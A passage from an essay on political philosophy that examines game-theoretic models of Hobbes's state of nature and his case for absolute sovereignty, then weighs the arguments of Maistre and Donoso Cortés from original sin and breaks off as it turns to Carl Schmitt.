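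The result depends heavily on how bad it is to be caught off guard. If we replace −10 with −100, holding back is the better choice only when fewer than one person in 101 is wicked. With −1, decent people would give up on peace only once half the population was wicked. So Hobbes's argument is strong where a surprise attack is usually fatal, but much weaker where people can survive the first blow or run away, or where they live in a village and know who the thieves are.

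Chung (2015), in *Hobbes's State of Nature*, likewise argues that Hobbes blames war mainly on uncertainty and not on selfishness.

In this example, if someone reliably imposes a penalty worth more than 10 on anybody who strikes, holding back becomes the best choice whatever other people do. But the three officers from the earlier example would have the same effect as long as they did not quarrel, so the arithmetic does not yet support giving a ruler unlimited power.

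### Which game is Hobbes describing?

David Gauthier's *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969) began a long debate about how to model the state of nature in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Gauthier compared the state of nature to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual peace to mutual attack. Changing the 2 in the table above to a 4 would make that game a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would then attack even a stranger he knew to be peaceful.

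Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, object that this reading leaves no room for fear or for the modest people Hobbes describes. They are right, because someone who will attack whatever others do has no need to wonder what sort of people they are, and Hobbes's people wonder about this constantly.

Gregory Kavka proposed a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If neighbours meet again and again, a reputation for treachery is harmful, and people may do better by keeping the peace. But if everyone knows which round is the last, nobody has a reason to cooperate in it, and therefore nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. If the game has no end, patient players can keep the peace by themselves. Jean Hampton therefore argued that war arises because some people are too short-sighted to realise that they are in a repeated game. Schaefer and Sohn reply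 that Hobbes never confines violence to encounters with fools. Hampton's reading also weakens the case for absolutism, because if far-sighted people can get along without a sovereign, better education might do some of the sovereign's work.

Michael Moehler treats the problem as an assurance game, in which each person would gladly hold back if he could be sure that the other would, as in the table when nobody is wicked. This captures Hobbes's emphasis on distrust, but it makes war avoidable, because universal peace is a stable outcome of the game and people who can talk to each other might well reach it. Schaefer and Sohn therefore want a model with several types of people who are uncertain about one another. Talk is then less useful, because an aggressor can promise peace as easily as anyone else. In their own model, people care about how much they have compared with others, and doubt about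 how much others care about this is enough to make trust break down.

Gabriella Slomp suggests that people would rather submit than fight. If so, the bold might subdue the timid, and there would be no war of all against all. Piirimäe thinks defensive glory prevents this, because people who will not let anyone undervalue them do not submit without resistance.

Hobbes's text best fits a problem of trust in which some people really are aggressors, which is roughly the situation in the 1/11 example. But Eggers, in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, warns that commentators tend to conflate three problems: how violence starts, why people keep covenants, and how they could set up a sovereign. A model may explain why strangers attack each other without showing that the remedy must be a single unlimited power. Hobbes argues for that separately, and his argument depends more on people's disagreements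 than on their violence.

### A covenant to which the ruler is not a party

Hobbes argues that people can end the war only by permanently handing over their strength to one man or one assembly and treating that ruler's decisions as their own. Promises alone are not enough, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". A few extra men on the other side could defeat a small alliance. If the members of a large crowd each follow their own judgement, they will obstruct one another and then fight. A commander who serves for one war only is not enough either, because his followers would fall out once they had won.

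In Hobbes's covenant, each subject says to every other, in effect, "I give up my right to govern myself to this man or assembly, on condition that you do the same." The sovereign promises nothing to his subjects, so he cannot break his word to them.

Hobbes argues against binding the sovereign by a promise to his subjects. The sovereign could not make a covenant with the people as a body, because they are not one body until they have a sovereign. If he made a separate covenant with each of them, some subject would sooner or later accuse him of breaking it, and he and other subjects might deny the charge. There would be "no judge to decide the controversy", and everyone would have to take up the sword again.

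Luther faced the same difficulty and left it to God to judge the ruler. Hobbes concludes that somebody on earth must make the final decision, and he gives that power to the sovereign because the subjects would reach thousands of different verdicts. This is a good argument against letting every subject decide when the ruler has broken the terms, but a weaker one against letting a standing court decide, and Hobbes has a separate reply to that proposal.

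The covenant has harsh consequences. Someone who votes against the chosen sovereign must accept him anyway, or else remain in a state of war, where anybody may kill him without injustice. Subjects have authorised whatever the sovereign does, so he can do wrong but cannot do them an injustice. When King David had the innocent Uriah killed, Hobbes says, he injured God but not Uriah. A conqueror whose victims submit to save their lives has the same rights as a ruler whom the people choose. Hobbes argues that people submit out of fear in both cases, either fear of the conqueror or fear of one another, so if fear cancelled promises, no subject would have to obey any ruler. This is hard to recognise as consent in the ordinary sense, but it fits his view that people need protection more than a choice of protector.

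### Powers that must stay together

Hobbes's sovereign makes the rules of property, judges disputes, decides on war and peace, raises money, appoints officers, and hands out punishments and honours. Hobbes thinks these powers are useless if separated. If a king gives away the army, keeping the courts is useless, because nobody will carry out their judgements. If he gives away the power to raise money, the army is useless. Any apparent grant of one of these powers is void unless he openly renounces the sovereignty itself.

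The same goes for the power to decide what people may teach. Luther had told princes to leave belief alone, because no judge can see into a heart. Hobbes replies, in effect, that the sovereign does not need to. People act on their opinions, so the sovereign should decide who may speak to crowds and who examines books before they are published. Hobbes even claims that a doctrine contrary to peace cannot be true. He has little basis for this, and he concedes that where falsehood has long prevailed, a new truth may "awake the war". He answers that a people ready to fight over an opinion was never really at peace.

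Hobbes most wants to suppress the opinion that subjects may judge for themselves whether the ruler's commands are just. In the preface to *De Cive*, he blames this private judgement for many rebellions. He finds a warning against it in the myth of Ixion, who tried to embrace the goddess Juno, caught hold of a cloud instead, and fathered the centaurs on it. Hobbes says that private men who try to embrace justice likewise produce opinions that are half human and half beast. In *Leviathan* he also calls it seditious to teach that acting against one's conscience is always a sin, because a citizen has already agreed to take the law as the "public conscience".

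Many Christian readers would have feared for their souls if they obeyed a wicked command. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hobbes reassured them that God will not hold a subject responsible for obeying outwardly without approving inwardly, because the action belongs to the sovereign. Luther's subject must refuse to fight for a prince whom he knows to be in the wrong, whereas Hobbes's may usually comply and leave the guilt to the sovereign. This removes a motive for rebellion, but also one of the few things that might stop a wicked order from being carried out.

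### The regress argument

Hobbes also argues by regress that the sovereign cannot be subject to law. If the laws stood above the sovereign, there would have to be a judge who could apply them to him and a power that could punish him. Whoever held that power would be a new sovereign. If he too were subject to law, someone else would have to be able to punish him, "and so continually without end". The regress can stop only at someone whom nobody else may judge.

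Hobbes puts the point more briefly at the end of chapter 20. Anyone who thinks the sovereign's power is too great and wants to reduce it must submit to a power that can limit it, and therefore to a greater one.

Hobbes uses this reasoning to identify the sovereign in states that seem to lack one. The kings of Sparta led its armies, but magistrates called ephors could limit them, so the ephors were sovereign. Where a king is elected, sovereignty depends on who has the right to choose his successor. If another person or assembly has that right, they were sovereign all along. If nobody has it, the state would dissolve when the king died, so he has a duty to name an heir, and his power was absolute from the start.

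The argument is a good one, and it does not depend on anyone being wicked. Saints who sincerely disagreed about what the law required would need a final judge as much as thieves would. Pessimism about human nature affects only what we expect to happen without a final judge. The saints might live with their disagreement, but Hobbes expects ordinary people to kill each other over it.

The argument also assumes that a series of limits must end with someone whom nobody limits. The three officers limit one another in a circle, so Hobbes still has to show that such an arrangement will fail.

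### Three factions and two masters

In a mixed government, king, lords and commons share supreme power. Hobbes thinks the name is a mistake, because powers that are divided "mutually destroy each other". In his example, a general assembly controls taxation, one man commands the army, and laws need the consent of both and of a third body. He calls this three factions, not one government. When they disagree, the country may lack good laws, but more often it lacks money. He accepts that God can be three persons without disagreement, but says that men cannot. He compares mixed government to a man he says he once saw with another man growing out of his side, complete with head, arms and stomach, and adds that the comparison would have been exact if a third man had been growing out of the other side.

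Hobbes also attacks the independent authority of the church because it gives every subject two masters. The civil ruler says what is law, the clergy say what is sin, and both expect obedience. The civil ruler's power is more visible, but people fear the unseen, so the clergy will always find supporters.

Hobbes's main evidence is the English Civil War. He argues that the English would never have split into armies if most of them had not believed that sovereignty was divided between the king, the Lords and the House of Commons. He also blames Rome's civil wars on the fact that neither the Senate nor the people claimed the whole power. These cases show that states with divided power sometimes fall into civil war, but not that the division caused the wars or how often such states survive.

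When critics ask where subjects have ever acknowledged a power as great as the one he describes, Hobbes dismisses the question. He says that even if everyone in the world built houses on sand, it would not follow that they should. He thinks making a commonwealth depends on certain rules, as arithmetic does, and not on practice alone, as tennis does. But then he cannot rely so heavily on what happened in England and Rome, because if practice counts as evidence, a long-lasting mixed government would count against him.

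### Not necessarily a king

This argument does not require the sovereign to be one person, and Hobbes almost always writes of a man or an assembly. He recognises only three kinds of commonwealth, monarchy, aristocracy and democracy, and gives all three the same power. He says people call monarchy "tyranny" and aristocracy "oligarchy" when they dislike them. He also says nobody is foolish enough to think that the Roman people held power by a contract with the Romans, who could depose them for breaking it. People imagine such a contract only for kings, and he suspects this is because they favour assemblies, in which they hope to sit.

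Hobbes is equally unimpressed by republics that boast of their freedom. Lucca had written LIBERTAS in large letters on its towers, but he argues that its citizens were no more exempt from serving the state than the sultan's subjects in Constantinople. *Leviathan* appeared two years after the execution of Charles I, when the House of Commons governed without king or Lords, and a reader could find in it a good case for obeying the Commons.

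Hobbes would therefore be satisfied with an elected chamber that no court or second house could overrule, but not with a hereditary king who needed parliament's consent to raise taxes. It is too simple to call him a royalist and his opponents democrats.

A sovereign assembly creates a small problem for Hobbes. It acts by majority vote, so its members must be willing to accept the procedure even when they lose. If proud and quarrelsome people can do that inside one chamber, perhaps they could also accept a procedure that divides power between two chambers.

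### What if the ruler is bad?

Hobbes himself raises the objection that subjects of an unlimited power live at the mercy of the ruler's "lusts and other irregular passions". He replies that human life always has some inconvenience, and that the worst any form of government can do to the people in general is scarcely noticeable beside the horrors of civil war. He adds that rulers press their subjects hard mostly because the subjects resist paying for their own defence. He compares self-love to a magnifying glass that makes every small payment look like a great grievance, and says people lack a telescope to show them the distant miseries that the payments prevent.

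The image is good, but taxes are a convenient example, since people who fear an absolute ruler are usually thinking of prison or execution. "The people in general" is convenient too, because a ruler might leave most of his subjects in peace while destroying a minority, for whom a civil war could hardly be worse. Whether bad rulers are worse than no rulers is a question of evidence, and Hobbes provides very little. The comparison also favours absolute sovereignty only if there is no alternative between it and civil war, so this reply depends on his attack on divided power.

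Hobbes's other reply is more interesting, and Luther offered nothing like it. Everyone who holds public power also has private interests, and will usually put them before the public interest when the two conflict, because people's passions are commonly stronger than their reason. Hobbes therefore favours a ruler whose private interest coincides with the public interest, and he thinks a monarch comes closest. A king cannot be rich, glorious or safe if his subjects are poor, contemptible or too weak to fight his enemies. But a corrupt member of an assembly may gain more from treachery, or even from a civil war, than from the country's prosperity.

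Hobbes also sees practical advantages in giving this power to a king rather than an assembly. A king can take advice in secret from people who know the subject. His decisions do not depend on who attends, as an assembly's do, and he cannot quarrel with himself out of envy. Hobbes admits that a king may strip a subject of everything he owns to enrich a favourite, and calls this a great and inevitable inconvenience. But he thinks assemblies are worse, because they have more favourites, and those favourites have more relatives.

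The argument from interest suits a pessimist well because it does not require a good king. But the king's interest protects his subjects only as a group. He needs a prosperous people, but he does not need any particular person to prosper. He could ruin or kill many of them, as David had Uriah killed, without becoming noticeably poorer.

The argument also requires a king who follows his interests, although Hobbes has just said that passion usually defeats reason. His account of kings in chapter 11 gives little reason to expect this either. Once their power is secure, he writes, they acquire a new desire, which may be for fame from conquest, for ease and sensual pleasure, or for flattery. In the preface to *De Cive*, Hobbes admits that monarchy's superiority is the one thing in the book that he has not demonstrated but "only probably stated".

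Hobbes's theory may offer a better defence of the ruler. Distrust makes decent people violent in the state of nature, but nobody inside the country can match the sovereign's power, so he has less to fear and less reason to strike first. His position would make him less dangerous than his subjects even if his character were no better than theirs.

Sovereigns fear their subjects, and Hobbes tells them to. He calls the popularity of a powerful subject a dangerous disease and gives Julius Caesar as his example. He recalls that the Athenians sometimes banished a man for the harm he might do rather than for any crime, and once banished Aristides for his reputation for justice. Hobbes thinks they had every right to do so. A sovereign can no more tell a loyal general from the next Caesar than a traveller can tell an honest stranger from a thief, so the sovereign too has a reason to strike first,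 and no one may lawfully stop him.

### The rebel's catechism

Hobbes holds that a covenant not to defend one's own body is void, so subjects keep the right of self-defence after the state is founded. In chapter 21 he says that a subject may disobey an order to kill or wound himself, to go without food or medicine, or not to resist attackers, even if the sovereign has justly condemned him. A subject need not confess to a crime without assurance of pardon. A man ordered to fight may send a capable substitute, and someone who runs away from a battle out of fear is a coward but not unjust, though a man who has enlisted or taken the sovereign's pay can no longer use fear as an excuse. The duty to obey lasts only as long as the sovereign can protect his subjects.

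Bishop John Bramhall, a contemporary of Hobbes, called *Leviathan* a "rebel's catechism" for passages like these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the difficulty that if each subject judges for himself whether the sovereign still protects him, private judgement has returned, and people seem never to have left the state of nature.

In *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), Hampton argued that Hobbes's case fails because people who obey only while they think obedience helps them survive have lent their power to the sovereign rather than surrendered it. They can take it back, which makes him something like their agent. On her view, Hobbes could not avoid this by changing a few sentences in chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, because the strong desire to stay alive that he thinks makes people need a sovereign also prevents them from giving themselves up to one completely.

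Hobbes has a better defence than Bramhall allowed. The subject's right to defend himself takes no right away from the sovereign. A condemned man may struggle on the scaffold, the sovereign may still have him executed, and Hobbes thinks that neither wrongs the other. The right also doesn't extend to resisting the sovereign in defence of another person, guilty or innocent, and a state can easily survive a few prisoners who fight their guards.

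The question the subject has to judge is also much narrower than the ones Hobbes thinks cause civil wars. Subjects can tell fairly easily whether soldiers are about to kill them. On less plain questions, such as whether a tax is just or a religion is true, Hobbes allows no private judgement against the law. Subjects also may not refuse to fight when the country needs everyone who can bear arms, because refusal would then defeat the purpose for which they set up the sovereign.

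This defence works well for individuals but less well for groups. Hobbes allows rebels who all expect to die for their rebellion to band together and protect one another. Although their rebellion was unjust, fighting for their lives afterwards is not. The sovereign can remove this excuse by offering a pardon. But a sovereign who intends to kill a large group whatever they do has no pardon to offer, so by Hobbes's own rules each of them may fight for his life.

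The rule about protection is more troublesome. When a sovereign is losing a civil war, each subject has to judge whether the sovereign can still provide protection. The answer depends partly on what other subjects decide, because the sovereign's strength consists of their obedience. If enough people expect the rest to desert, they have good reason to look for another protector early. The sovereign can then collapse, much as a bank does when its depositors panic.

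Hampton seems right that the sovereign's power depends on his subjects' continued willingness to obey. But this does not make the sovereign answerable to them in the sense that matters for absolute sovereignty, because no court can try him and no law allows his subjects to remove him. Even if they desert him en masse, they are not exercising a legal right to judge him. Hobbes can therefore keep his legal conclusion, but he loses the assurance that an absolute sovereign will be secure.

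In chapter 30 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that the threat of punishment cannot by itself maintain the sovereign's rights, because people who do not know they have a duty to obey will see punishment as an act of war and fight back once they think they are strong enough. The sovereign must therefore have them taught their duty, at regular times set apart from work. Hobbes expects ordinary people to learn it easily, since their minds are "like clean paper" unless powerful or learned men have spoiled them. So in his theory, fear leads people to make the covenant, but they must also be taught to keep it. If teaching can persuade a whole nation to accept an unlimited ruler, it is not obvious why it could not persuade them to accept a limited one.

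## Maistre and Donoso Cortés: original sin against self-government

Hobbes expected ordinary people to obey once someone explained why they should. Joseph de Maistre thought that inviting people to examine such explanations had caused disorder in the first place. A frightened man with sound reason can work out that he needs a sovereign and help to set one up, but a man whose reason has been damaged by sin, along with his desires, will probably do both badly.

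Maistre came to this view in middle age. Richard Lebrun's introduction to his 1974 translation of Maistre's *Considerations on France* describes the young Maistre as a reforming magistrate in Chambéry. He helped push through changes that let peasants buy out their feudal dues, belonged to Masonic lodges for about sixteen years, and at first welcomed the Revolution of 1789. He turned against it within months and fled when a French army invaded Savoy in 1792. By 1794 he had decided that God was using the Revolution both to punish France and to restore it. He thought events were carrying the revolutionaries along, though they believed they were in control.

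### Why nobody can write a constitution

France adopted three written constitutions between 1791 and 1795. In the *Considerations* (1797), Maistre argues that the latest would fail like the others because human beings can modify things but never create them, just as a gardener can plant a tree but not make one. He also complains that the drafters had written for "man" in general, when he had met Frenchmen, Italians and Russians but never "man".

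Maistre went further in the *Study on Sovereignty*, which, according to Garay's *De Maistre y su Etude sur la souveraineté*, he wrote between 1794 and 1796 but which was not published until 1870. He argues that human reason, left to its own resources, is "perfectly worthless" for creating or preserving a state because it produces only disputes. A child's cradle should therefore be surrounded by dogmas, so that he already has his opinions about conduct when he begins to reason. Maistre calls these opinions "prejudices" because people hold them before examining them, not because they are false. He thinks government is a kind of religion, which collapses once each subject judges its principles for himself. Hobbes also feared private judgement, but he asked readers to judge his case for giving it up, whereas Maistre would have preferred the question never to arise.

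Maistre's *Essay on the Generative Principle of Political Constitutions*, written in 1809, also argues that no human being can have made a fundamental law, because nobody has the right to repeal such a law and whoever makes a law can also repeal it. Fundamental law must therefore come from God by way of custom. Writing can only record it, and Maistre concludes that a constitution is weaker the more written articles it has.

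This argument does not depend on original sin, since it would apply equally to a nation of angels. Maistre also overlooks the possibility of lawmakers making a law that they cannot change by themselves. The United States Congress cannot amend the Constitution unless three quarters of the states agree. Enough people could still change the Constitution, so it isn't fundamental in Maistre's strict sense, but it has lasted. In the *Considerations*, he put the odds at a thousand to one that the Americans would not build their planned capital, or would not call it Washington, or that Congress would not sit there, but Congress moved to Washington in 1800.

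The argument from disputes depends on sin only a little more, because honest people also disagree about constitutions. Maistre makes better use of sin when he explains why people need a government at all.

### A just mind and a perverse will

Maistre opens the first chapter of book II of *Du pape* (1819, translated as *The Pope*) by saying that man is just in his intelligence and perverse in his will. Man could not live in society without a sense of justice, but he would need no government there if his will were good. Since he is "at once moral and corrupt", Maistre argues, someone must govern him, or society would be both necessary and impossible. Garrard, in *Joseph de Maistre's Civilization and its Discontents*, compares this view of man with Freud's, in which social and antisocial impulses conflict.

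Maistre had called reason worthless, so it is surprising that he also considers human intelligence just. He explains that people mean to be just whenever they have no personal interest in the matter. A thief can see that theft is wrong when somebody robs him. On this account, sin corrupts reason mainly through self-interest, which would explain why people judge constitutions badly, since everyone has something to gain or lose from one.

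Maistre uses the same point to defend the ruler. Most cases that come before a sovereign do not concern him personally, just as most trials do not concern the judge. Even the most dissolute prince lets his courts prosecute ordinary crimes. This argument improves on Luther's because it gives a reason to expect a bad man to govern tolerably. Luther could say only that God sends bad princes to bad peoples.

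The sovereign may rarely have a personal interest in a matter, but the exceptions include taxes, the succession, war and the treatment of his critics. A judge with an interest in a case can hand it to another judge, but a sovereign has nobody to hand it to. The argument also applies to subjects. If people are fair when they have nothing at stake, then so are jurors, who have no more interest in most murder cases than the king has.

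Maistre accepts that absolute power can do harm, and he says that Europe's greatest problem is how to restrain sovereign power without destroying it. He argues that a constitution, the usual answer, fails because whoever could enforce it against the sovereign would be stronger than the sovereign and would replace him. A right to resist tyrants fails too, since someone has to decide how many cruel acts make a tyranny, and a court with that power already holds part of the sovereignty. This is almost the same as Hobbes's regress argument. Maistre concludes that "we are placed between two abysses".

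In the third chapter, Maistre says that all sovereignty is "absolute and infallible". By infallible he means that nobody has the standing to say the sovereign is wrong. Elsewhere in the book he admits that earthly rulers make mistakes, but says that society must suppose they do not, or it will dissolve. He also says that a sovereign is absolute only within the limits set by his country's fundamental laws. In England, he argues, the king is limited but the sovereignty is not, because king, Lords and Commons can do anything when they agree.

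Hobbes had called that arrangement three factions, but Maistre calls it a sovereign. If three bodies that can block one another count as an absolute sovereign, the regress argument gives no reason to prefer an absolute king. Maistre would probably accept this. Patheos' *Authority, Absolutism and Infallibility in Joseph de Maistre IV* points out that he preferred monarchy but thought the best form of government varied from nation to nation.

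### "Too wicked to be free"

Maistre's best-known remark about human nature comes from the third book of *The Pope*: "man in general, if left to himself, is too wicked to be free." The remark is part of a history of slavery that credits the papacy with ending slavery, though out of context it sounds like a reason to put everyone under a despot.

Maistre argues that slavery existed everywhere before Christianity and that no ancient philosopher proposed to abolish it. By his figures, Athens had forty thousand slaves and twenty thousand citizens. He agrees with the ancients that a government cannot control a whole nation of free people by itself. It needs either slavery, which reduces the number of wills at work in the state, or religion, which improves them. Christianity could therefore free the slaves gradually, and Maistre praises Pope Alexander III for declaring in 1167 that Christians ought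 to be exempt from slavery.

The words "if left to himself" matter because Maistre thinks that people with enough religion can be free. But in the same context, he warns nations that reject the papacy not to abolish slavery where it still exists, because he thinks a great political calamity would follow. He gave Russia similar advice about its serfs.

That prediction was largely wrong. Britain, a Protestant country, freed the slaves in most of its colonies in the 1830s, Denmark and the Netherlands later did the same, and none of their governments fell as a result. Russia freed its serfs in 1861 and did have revolutions in 1905 and 1917, but a defender of Maistre would have to show that emancipation caused them.

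### What the executioner is for

Maistre's *St Petersburg Dialogues* appeared in 1821, a few months after his death. In them a Count, a Senator and a young Chevalier discuss why a just God allows so much suffering. In the first dialogue the Count, who usually speaks for Maistre, describes an executioner at work. The executioner ties a criminal down in front of a silent crowd and breaks his bones with an iron bar, then goes home, eats his dinner and sleeps. Nobody wants the executioner for a friend, yet the Count calls him "the horror and the bond of human association" and says that without him thrones would fall and society would disappear.

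Luther had disparagingly called princes God's hangmen. Maistre makes the state depend on an actual hangman, who deters people from crime and also carries out a punishment that God has delegated to kings. In the fourth dialogue, the Count answers a question from Voltaire's poem on the Lisbon earthquake of 1755, which asks why we suffer under a just master. He replies that we deserve it, because original sin has left nobody innocent, and so suffering atones for guilt that everyone shares.

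The Count even says that a man executed for a crime he did not commit may have deserved to die for another that nobody knows about. No miscarriage of justice could count against such a theory, and Luther's explanation of bad princes had the same defect.

Maistre uses war in a similar way in the seventh dialogue. The Senator points out that people honour soldiers, who kill the innocent, and shun the executioner, who kills the guilty. He also recalls that Peter the Great needed all his strength of character to make Russians cut off their beards, but had only to speak to send them into battle. The Senator thinks neither interest nor fear can explain such obedience. He concludes that war is divine and that the earth is an enormous altar on which living things must die until evil is gone.

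The remark about beards is a bigger problem for Hobbes than the theology is. Hobbes relied on the fear of death to make people obey and keep obeying. If men will walk into cannon fire on command but riot over their beards, he overestimated that fear. Their willingness to fight doesn't show that they are atoning for their sins, since soldiers also fight out of loyalty to their friends or because their officers shoot deserters.

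### A judge for kings

Because Maistre does not let subjects judge a king, he has to explain what can be done about a tyrant like Nero. Every general law, he says, needs somebody who can grant exceptions to it, including the law that subjects must obey. Medieval popes had claimed the power to release subjects from their oath of allegiance, which Maistre thinks was a sensible arrangement. He argues that a pope who suspends one king does not attack kingship, just as a court does not abolish fatherhood when it takes children away from a cruel father.

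Maistre says he is not preaching papal power over sovereigns, only pointing out how odd it is to love constitutions and hate popes. But if sovereigns must have legal limits, he would entrust those limits to the pope. He argues that the pope is one known person who can follow rules, whereas a people can resist only by insurrection. The pope also lives far away and asks for nothing for himself. He is "always aged, unmarried, and a priest", which Maistre estimates rules out ninety-nine hundredths of the errors and passions that disturb states.

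This is a check in the ordinary sense, since one holder of power can stop another. Maistre concedes a great deal by agreeing that kings sometimes need a judge and that an outsider can judge them without causing anarchy. But he allows no one to judge the pope. "If the Pope can be judged, who shall be his judge?" he asks in book I, criticizing Bossuet, a French bishop who had taught that nobody could judge Louis XIV but that the French clergy could examine the pope's decrees. The criticism is fair, but Maistre keeps unlimited power in place by giving it to the pope.

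The pope would be able to veto what the king of Spain did, but not to tax Spaniards or command their army, which would make him less dangerous than a king but also much weaker. When Gregory VII declared the German king Henry IV deposed in 1076, the princes elected a rival, civil war followed, and Gregory eventually died in exile. In 1809 Pius VII excommunicated those responsible for seizing the Papal States, and Napoleon's men arrested him. A pope without soldiers needs somebody else to enforce his judgement, and if the king's subjects do it, the result looks very much like insurrection.

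Maistre's trust in old, unmarried men is hard to share. Pope Alexander VI was an unmarried priest, but he had several children and helped one of them, Cesare Borgia, carve out a duchy in Italy. Maistre himself sometimes judged popes. When Pius VII agreed to crown Napoleon in 1804, Maistre wrote in a private letter that the crimes of Alexander VI were less revolting than this decision.

The Victorian politician John Morley observed in an essay in *Critical Miscellanies* that Maistre defended papal infallibility on social and political grounds, and Morley seems to be right. Maistre argues first that society needs a final judge and then that the pope is that judge, so an unbeliever could follow the argument and also ask whether another judge would do.

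### Donoso Cortés and the two thermometers

Maistre could still hope that kings and popes would recover their authority. Juan Donoso Cortés (1809–1853), a Spanish politician and diplomat, had largely lost that hope by 1849. He had once been a liberal and had defended representative government in lectures in Madrid in 1836–37 (McNamara, 2022, *Juan Donoso Cortés*). In 1848 revolutions broke out across much of Europe, and Spain's prime minister, General Narváez, suspended constitutional guarantees. Donoso Cortés defended Narváez in parliament on 4 January 1849 and became famous throughout Europe for the speech.

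Donoso says that only two things restrain people, religion from within and political repression from without. He compares them to two thermometers and calls it a law of history that when the religious one falls, the political one must rise. The first Christians, he argues, needed no government among themselves. As faith weakened, governments acquired standing armies, then police, then a centralised administration, which he describes as a million arms, a million eyes and a million ears. The telegraph then let them be everywhere at once. He predicts a tyranny larger than any in antiquity, because steamships and railways have removed the physical obstacles to it and divided opinions have removed the moral ones.

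Donoso turns Maistre's choice between slavery and religion into a scale, and he doubts that a nation can move back along it toward religion. He says he has known individuals who lost their faith and recovered it, but never a nation that did. If the choice were between liberty and dictatorship, he would vote for liberty, but he thinks the real choice is between a dictatorship from below, by insurrection, and a dictatorship from above, by the government. He prefers the government's dictatorship, which he likens to a sabre, to the dagger of insurrection because he considers the sabre nobler.

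Donoso's law of the thermometers does not fit the evidence well. In Spain, the Inquisition had combined religious discipline with outward force for more than three centuries. Few people go to church in present-day Denmark and Sweden, yet neither country has the political repression he would have predicted. Even in 1848, not every country faced his choice between two dictatorships. That year the Dutch king accepted a new constitution that made ministers responsible to parliament, and the Netherlands had neither a revolution nor a dictator.

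Donoso also neglects the dictator's own nature. If religion has lost its hold on a whole generation, it has presumably lost its hold on the generals too. The pope and centuries of custom at least restrained Maistre's king, but only the emergency limits Donoso's dictator. Donoso seems to have come to see some of this himself. Because Spain still had a parliament, he was able to attack the corruption of Narváez's government in a speech there in December 1850, and Narváez resigned within weeks.

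*Dogma and Dictatorship* (1998), a dissertation on Donoso's thought, places Maistre in the first generation of reaction against liberalism and Carl Schmitt in the third. Schmitt treated the change from Maistre to Donoso as a move from legitimacy to dictatorship.

### Was Maistre a forerunner of fascism?

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that Maistre's influence went further than Schmitt. In a 1990 essay in The New York Review of Books, he called Maistre the first theorist in a tradition that culminated in Charles Maurras, a French nationalist whom he describes as a precursor of fascists. Berlin argues that Maistre understood how strongly people want to dominate, to submit and to sacrifice themselves, and that he imagined a totalitarian society before anyone built one. Berlin also quotes the French critic Émile Faguet, who called Maistre the apostle of "a monstrous trinity composed of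 Pope, King, and Hangman".

Berlin's best evidence comes from Maistre's views on belief. Maistre advised the Russian government to hold back the spread of science and keep it from the lower classes. He also wrote that people who rob a nation of its dogmas deserve to hang like burglars. He wanted the state and the church to settle people's beliefs before they could reason about them. Luther, by contrast, had told princes in 1523 that they had no authority over belief, and even Hobbes mainly wanted to control what people taught in public.

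Several specialists reject Berlin's conclusion. Carolina Armenteros, in *The French Idea of History* (2011), presents Maistre as a subtle historical thinker who linked the Enlightenment to the nineteenth century and whose heirs included utopian socialists. Lebrun, in his introduction to the *Considerations*, stresses that Maistre was a reforming magistrate and notes that he did not object to England's existing system, only to the claim that its people were sovereign. Jean-Yves Pranchère, in *L'Autorité contre les Lumières* (2004), treats Maistre as a real enemy of the Enlightenment, but argues that his theory of authority is Catholic and leaves the state under a higher law.

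The critics are more convincing about fascism itself. A fascist leader appoints himself, mobilises the masses and promises a new order. Maistre thought that nobody can create a new order, and he wanted the masses to stay out of politics. Berlin himself says that Maistre placed power in ancient institutions, not in self-appointed individuals. The link through Maurras is also awkward, because Pope Pius XI condemned Maurras's movement in 1926. Berlin is still right that Maistre's plans for schools and books go well beyond absolute sovereignty.

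### How would anyone recognise the rightful ruler?

If people's reason is too corrupt to design a constitution, it is presumably also too corrupt to identify the authority they ought to obey. In 1797 a Frenchman could give his loyalty to the republican government in Paris or to an exiled Bourbon. By 1805 he could also choose an emperor whom the pope had consecrated. If his judgement is worthless, he cannot rely on it to see that Maistre is right that he should obey the Bourbon.

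Maistre answers that a subject does not have to choose the authority he lives under. He grows up under it and learns to revere it, much as he learns French without first approving its grammar. Maistre believes that Providence uses time to sort the institutions that deserve to last from those that do not. He admits that many royal houses began by seizing power, and he suggests the phrase "legitimate usurpation" for beginnings that time has made respectable.

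This is a reasonable answer for quiet times, and the comparison with language is a good one, because long use can produce something better than any one person could design. But it helps much less once a tradition has broken, as the French one had, or when two traditions conflict. Maistre himself argued against the French church's long tradition of independence. He also converted several Russian noblewomen to Catholicism, which meant persuading them to give up the dogmas they had been raised with.

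The appeal to Providence has the same problem. On Maistre's account, God sent both the king and the Revolution, so somebody has to judge which of them God means to keep. Maistre also argues that Britain's muddled constitution must be divine, because it has survived and a merely human one would have collapsed, and Berlin accuses him of arguing in a circle.

If survival is a sign of Providence's favor, as Maistre held, divided power has done rather well. In 1819 he thought that the English settlement of 1688 was already shaking, but Parliament still governs Britain. The American Constitution has been in force since 1789. The Bourbons, whose return he had rightly predicted, lost the French throne again in 1830. He had also predicted that they would not last. His case for trusting old institutions over new designs may still be a good one, but it supports keeping Parliament in England as strongly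 as it supported restoring the king in France.

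## Schmitt: dangerous man and the power to decide

Maistre and Donoso Cortés based their case for absolute rule on the fall of Adam. By the 1920s this was an awkward foundation for Carl Schmitt, a German constitutional lawyer. Many of his readers did not believe in the fall, the Kaiser was gone, and under the new constitution all authority came from the people. Schmitt admired both writers and kept much of their conclusion, but he argued for it from a claim that an atheist could accept.

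Schmitt makes the claim in section 7 of *The Concept of the Political*, a 1927 article that he expanded into a book in 1932 (current English edition 2007). He says one could sort every theory of the state by whether it takes man to be good or evil by nature, and he finds that "all genuine political theories presuppose man to be evil". His list of genuine theorists includes Machiavelli, Hobbes and Hegel, as well as the two Catholic thinkers he admired.

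### Evil without guilt

Schmitt uses "evil" to mean dangerous. He says evil can appear as corruption or cowardice, but also as brutality or mere vitality, and a political thinker needs to know only whether man is dangerous or harmless. He likes animal fables for this reason. In one that Churchill told in 1928, the animals discuss disarmament, and each sincerely believes that its own teeth, claws or horns serve only to keep the peace.

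The danger in Schmitt's state of nature is enmity between groups, such as nations or classes, rather than between individuals, as in Hobbes's. A country full of gentle people could therefore still be dangerous to its neighbours.

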